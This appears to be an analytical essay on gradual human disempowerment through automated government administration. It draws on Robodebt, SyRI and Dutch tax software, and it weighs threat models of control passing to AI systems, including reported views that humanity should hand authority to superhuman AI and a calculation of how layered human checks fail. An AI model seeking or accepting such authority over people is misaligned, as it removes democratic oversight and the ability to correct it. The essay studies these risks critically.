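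Software decided about 90% of Dutch tax returns, which is good evidence that it reduces the need for caseworkers. The evidence that it reduces staff numbers is weaker, because the US tax agency's largest staff cuts came before automation. Casework is also a small part of what a state needs from people. If 2% of a country's workers decided individual cases, a state that replaced them all would still depend on the other 98% for taxes, and on the whole population to obey the law.

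The claim that AI pursues existing incentives more effectively fits Robodebt well, even though its software only did simple arithmetic. The government already wanted to recover money from claimants. When officials had to investigate each mismatch, staffing limited how many false debts a bad method could create, but automation removed that limit.

These cases offer little evidence that the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) describes how promises of efficiency bring technology companies into government. Its example is Palantir, an American data-analysis company. One of its executives said in 2021 that it wanted to be the government's "central operating system". But a company's ambition does not show that it can steer policy, and none of the administrative cases shows a supplier using its place in an office to change the law.

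The cases also don't show the decisive step in gradual disempowerment, in which a government listens to its citizens less because it needs fewer of them. Australia and South Africa kept using some faulty systems, but the wish to save money is enough to explain this. The cases don't show a permanent loss either, because courts or governments ended SyRI, Robodebt and the streaming tool.

### Whose control is lost

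People who worry about losing control to automated systems may have any of four groups in mind.

| Group | What losing control means | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | They cannot learn why a decision went against them, or get it changed | South Africans who could not submit new evidence on appeal |
| Frontline officials | They cannot depart from the software's result | Australian aged-care assessors |
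| Legislatures | Software keeps applying an old rule after they change the law | Australian jobseeker penalties after 2022 |
| Humanity | People cannot change course together, even if most of them want to | None so far |

When officials lose discretion, others can gain. When the Dutch legislature fixed the penalties for speeding, police officers and prosecutors lost their discretion, but the legislature gained control because its rule now applied to every driver. Automating student grants took power from officials who had judged a student by his car, and some applicants were surely better off.

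Even if every official lost discretion, humanity would lose control only if voters, courts and legislatures were also unable to change course. This would have to happen in so many countries that people could not copy one where things still worked.

Control can also shift without any change in formal powers. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) gives the example of Tang China, where emperors used court eunuchs to send military orders because the regular civil service was too slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to prioritise some reports and delay others, and so influenced which problems the emperor treated as urgent. Niu sees a similar role for AI systems that find documents, summarise them and draft decisions. Britain's asylum summaries already play this role on a small scale.

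Niu also analysed data from a range of countries for 2016 to 2024. Higher state capacity and more digital administration were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in the use and development of AI. Capable governments may deal with failures internally, before the public hears of them, or they may have fewer failures. Counts of public incidents cannot separate these two explanations.

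### What a benefits system still lacks

A benefits system carries out aims that people have chosen, and other people check it. People decided how generous Australia's disability support should be, and human auditors, judges and ombudsmen found fault with automated systems. For humanity to lose control, AI would have to take over much of the goal-setting and oversight as well. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI how to write legislation, and reviews of AI decisions that rely on more AI.

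Small steps in this direction have already happened. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) says that everyone who works on rules for AI probably uses chatbots for tasks like research and editing. Helping with research is far less than choosing a government's aims, but an assistant that drafts every option has some influence on which one a minister picks.

States would also have to depend much less on their citizens' money. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process, before they lose their reasons to look after people. It predicts that if AI displaces workers, states will raise most of their revenue from AI. But a state that relied on this tax would need AI companies more than it needed workers. The tax could pay for benefits while creating the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

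Rentier states are also a less frightening precedent than they may seem. *Position* claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens there have received jobs and public services paid for with oil money but have little political power, so they are closer to relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions can apparently survive when a state gets a large income from something other than its citizens' work, at least while the state still needs people for most other things.

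The last missing element is irreversibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) judges reversibility by whether people could take a task back in practice, since a formal right to do so is of little use without the knowledge and staff to exercise it. By this standard, each office might be able to take back its tasks on its own, even if a whole government could not take them all back.

Suppose 50 offices each keep 5 experienced officials and need 20 to go back to deciding cases by hand. If one office's software fails, that office can borrow 15 officials from the others. But the offices have only 250 in total, enough for 12 offices at once, while all 50 would need 1,000. All 50 are very unlikely to fail together if each uses different software. If they all use the same supplier's model, a single fault could make them all fail, and someone who assessed each office separately would miss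 this risk.

### Ministers, suppliers and human goals

Much of the power that officials lost went to other people. Austrian ministries choose which decisions to automate, and designers decide what vague legal terms mean in the code. On this view, the danger is the familiar one that a few people hold too much power, though voters can still remove a minister.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power among a few people, but they think people could also lose power to the AI systems themselves. AI may do too much work too quickly for anyone to supervise it closely. Even the IT experts could not isolate the rules in the Dutch tax software. That software is a modest example of people losing power to a system, because it is hard to say who gained the power that officials lost.

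*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats AI as an extension of a bureaucracy's structure, for which people remain responsible. This is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but a minister who is responsible for a system she does not understand may be able to do little more than resign when it fails.

A second objection is that people still set the goals. Legislatures have long delegated work to agencies that know more than they do. As Caputo explains, American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to delegate questions of major importance explicitly. Courts that can't judge the technical merits can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo draws on this experience to argue for limited delegation to AI, with review. *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by the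 legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, is among the works Caputo cites on whether agencies' own use of AI can satisfy such doctrines.

People chose Robodebt's aim and method. This did not prevent the harm, but it meant that an inquiry could question those people and publish what it learned.

The comparison with agencies also has a weak point, because agencies employ people who live under the laws they apply and can resign, testify or talk to a journalist. Such people have always helped make administrative law work. Caputo expects that techniques for examining how an AI system reaches its conclusions might give people more insight into AI than they have into officials. If so, they could make up for some of what is lost when AI replaces officials, but a government would need to know that the techniques work before depending on them.

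*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the simpler reply that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People have kept these powers in every democracy in the cases. But this doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because in their milder scenario people keep the vote and it gradually matters less.

### Resistance and correction

Jedlička objects that society is passive in scenarios of gradual disempowerment. These scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse, such as AI profits that pay for lobbying, but leave out feedback that slows it, such as strikes, lawsuits and new laws. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. People who lose skilled jobs to AI may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. Countries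 also have different institutions, so the same technology need not have the same result everywhere.

The administrative cases support much of this. Canada kept officers in charge of refusals while Australia sent out automated debt notices, and campaigners repeatedly forced governments to back down. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to stop the process, but say little about the many partial victories that could change its course.

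Expecting gradual disempowerment could make it more or less likely. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture by Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball said that people in the AI industry widely assume AI will take increasing control of governing bodies and companies, which they see as inevitable rather than good. This belief can help bring about that outcome if it discourages people from resisting. Jedlička thinks that fear of the outcome could instead provoke enough opposition to prevent it.

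Jedlička concedes that early choices about a technology can become hard to reverse, and that past successes may mislead us, because only societies that escaped earlier dangers are here to draw comfort from them. Another reason for caution is that past corrections relied on human staff, courts and journalists. If AI took over their work as well, past corrections would be weak evidence that future mistakes would be corrected.

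How serious this is depends on who corrected the mistakes. Frontline staff recognised Robodebt's false debts but could not stop the scheme. It ended after a claimant and her lawyers took the government to court. Judges also stopped SyRI, and in Britain journalists had described the sham-marriage model before a legal charity challenged it. Even if these governments had automated all their casework, they could still have faced the people who were most effective at correcting them. Automating the courts, audit bodies and newsrooms, or making them rely on the government's own systems for information, would be more dangerous.

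These correctors also can't act on a failure until they hear about it. Robodebt was conspicuous because it sent people demands for money. Software that failed to tell people about a benefit they could claim might harm as many people, but they would have no letter to show a lawyer. If Niu is right that efficient administrations absorb failures quietly, such errors could last a long time.

AI can also help people correct wrong government decisions. Claimants already use language models to understand the rules and draft complaints, and a legal charity could use one to search thousands of refusals for a common fault. Whether AI makes wrong decisions harder to correct overall depends partly on whether claimants, judges and journalists have systems as good as the government's.

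### Efficiency, trust and the feeling of control

Resistance depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and a survey experiment suggests that efficiency could make people both more trusting and more uneasy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom from an online panel and analysed answers from 1,198. Each person read three short texts, on tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work, and others described AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it made them.

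The table shows average answers, with perceived loss of control measured from 1 to 7.

| Text | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependence | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Hearing about the benefits of AI raised trust by 0.50 points but also increased the sense of lost control by 0.36. Both effects are moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance. The texts about risks had a much larger effect. After reading about dependence, 81.6% of people gave answers above the midpoint of the control scale, compared with 45.4% of those who read about officials. The other two risks produced similar results.

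Part of the rise in trust may come from how one question was worded. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people who had just read about faster services would be more inclined to agree. The effect of reading about the risks is also hard to attribute to AI alone, because no group read about comparable faults in offices run by people. Bad news about any public service might lower trust and make people feel powerless.

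Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which early gains encourage governments to use more AI until people become aware of the costs and withdraw their support. Their experiment makes this plausible but could not show it happening, because most participants finished in under seven minutes and the study did not follow them over time.

It also measured only how people felt, for example by asking whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". Reading a hypothetical text can change someone's answer without changing their power to appeal or to vote a government out. To measure actual control, researchers would have to find out how often people get wrong decisions reversed, how long this takes, and whether a legislature's instructions change what the software does.

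People's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have. Nobody had to tell people that they were in a SyRI risk report, so someone could lose control over her data without feeling the loss. A Dutch student in the 1960s who explained his situation to an official in person may have felt that he had a say, although the official had already decided when he saw the car. Perceived control still matters to Jedlička's argument, because people are more likely to resist if they feel they are losing control.

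### When many tasks amount to governing

A public dispute in November 2026 concerned the difference between doing a government's tasks and governing. The news outlet Axios reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Axios also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

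Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei considered handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions do not justify giving up self-government.

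That comparison bears directly on the proportionality test. If a state may not trade self-government for efficiency, a court should not weigh one against the other. Amodei also said that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs or to prevent AI from developing more powerful systems too independently, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

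The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Dario Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. The journalist Garrison Lovely also objected, in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), that nobody had voted to replace people with machines. A parliament can vote on a law that automates benefit decisions, but it has much less say over whether companies build systems that could do most people's jobs.

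Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. Software that calculates one person's benefit completes a task, while software that decides how much all disabled people should receive would be governing. Much administrative work falls between the two. The task of the Dutch student grant system's designers was to write code, but their interpretation of the travel expense rules applied to every student until a court rejected it.

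The number of tasks a government automates does not settle whether it has handed over the work of governing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and someone could do the same for governments. But an office could let software grant every routine claim and remain firmly under parliament's control, if people wrote the conditions and checked the results. A ministry might give up more control by having AI write every briefing, even if officials still made every decision.

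Suppose AI drafts a minister's options, fills in the details of a bill, decides claims, sorts the complaints and summarises the errors for parliament, with a different person responsible for signing off each stage. If each of the five independently looks at the facts behind the AI's work in 20% of cases, the chance that nobody does so for a given problem is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they look in only 5% of cases, it is 77%. If one of them always looked and the other four never did, the chance would fall to zero with the same number of checks as at 20%, though that person could still miss the problem. A legislature that wants AI to do the tasks without governing could therefore keep one whole stage for people. Sorting complaints would be a good choice, because complaints come from outside the system and can reveal mistakes made at any other stage.
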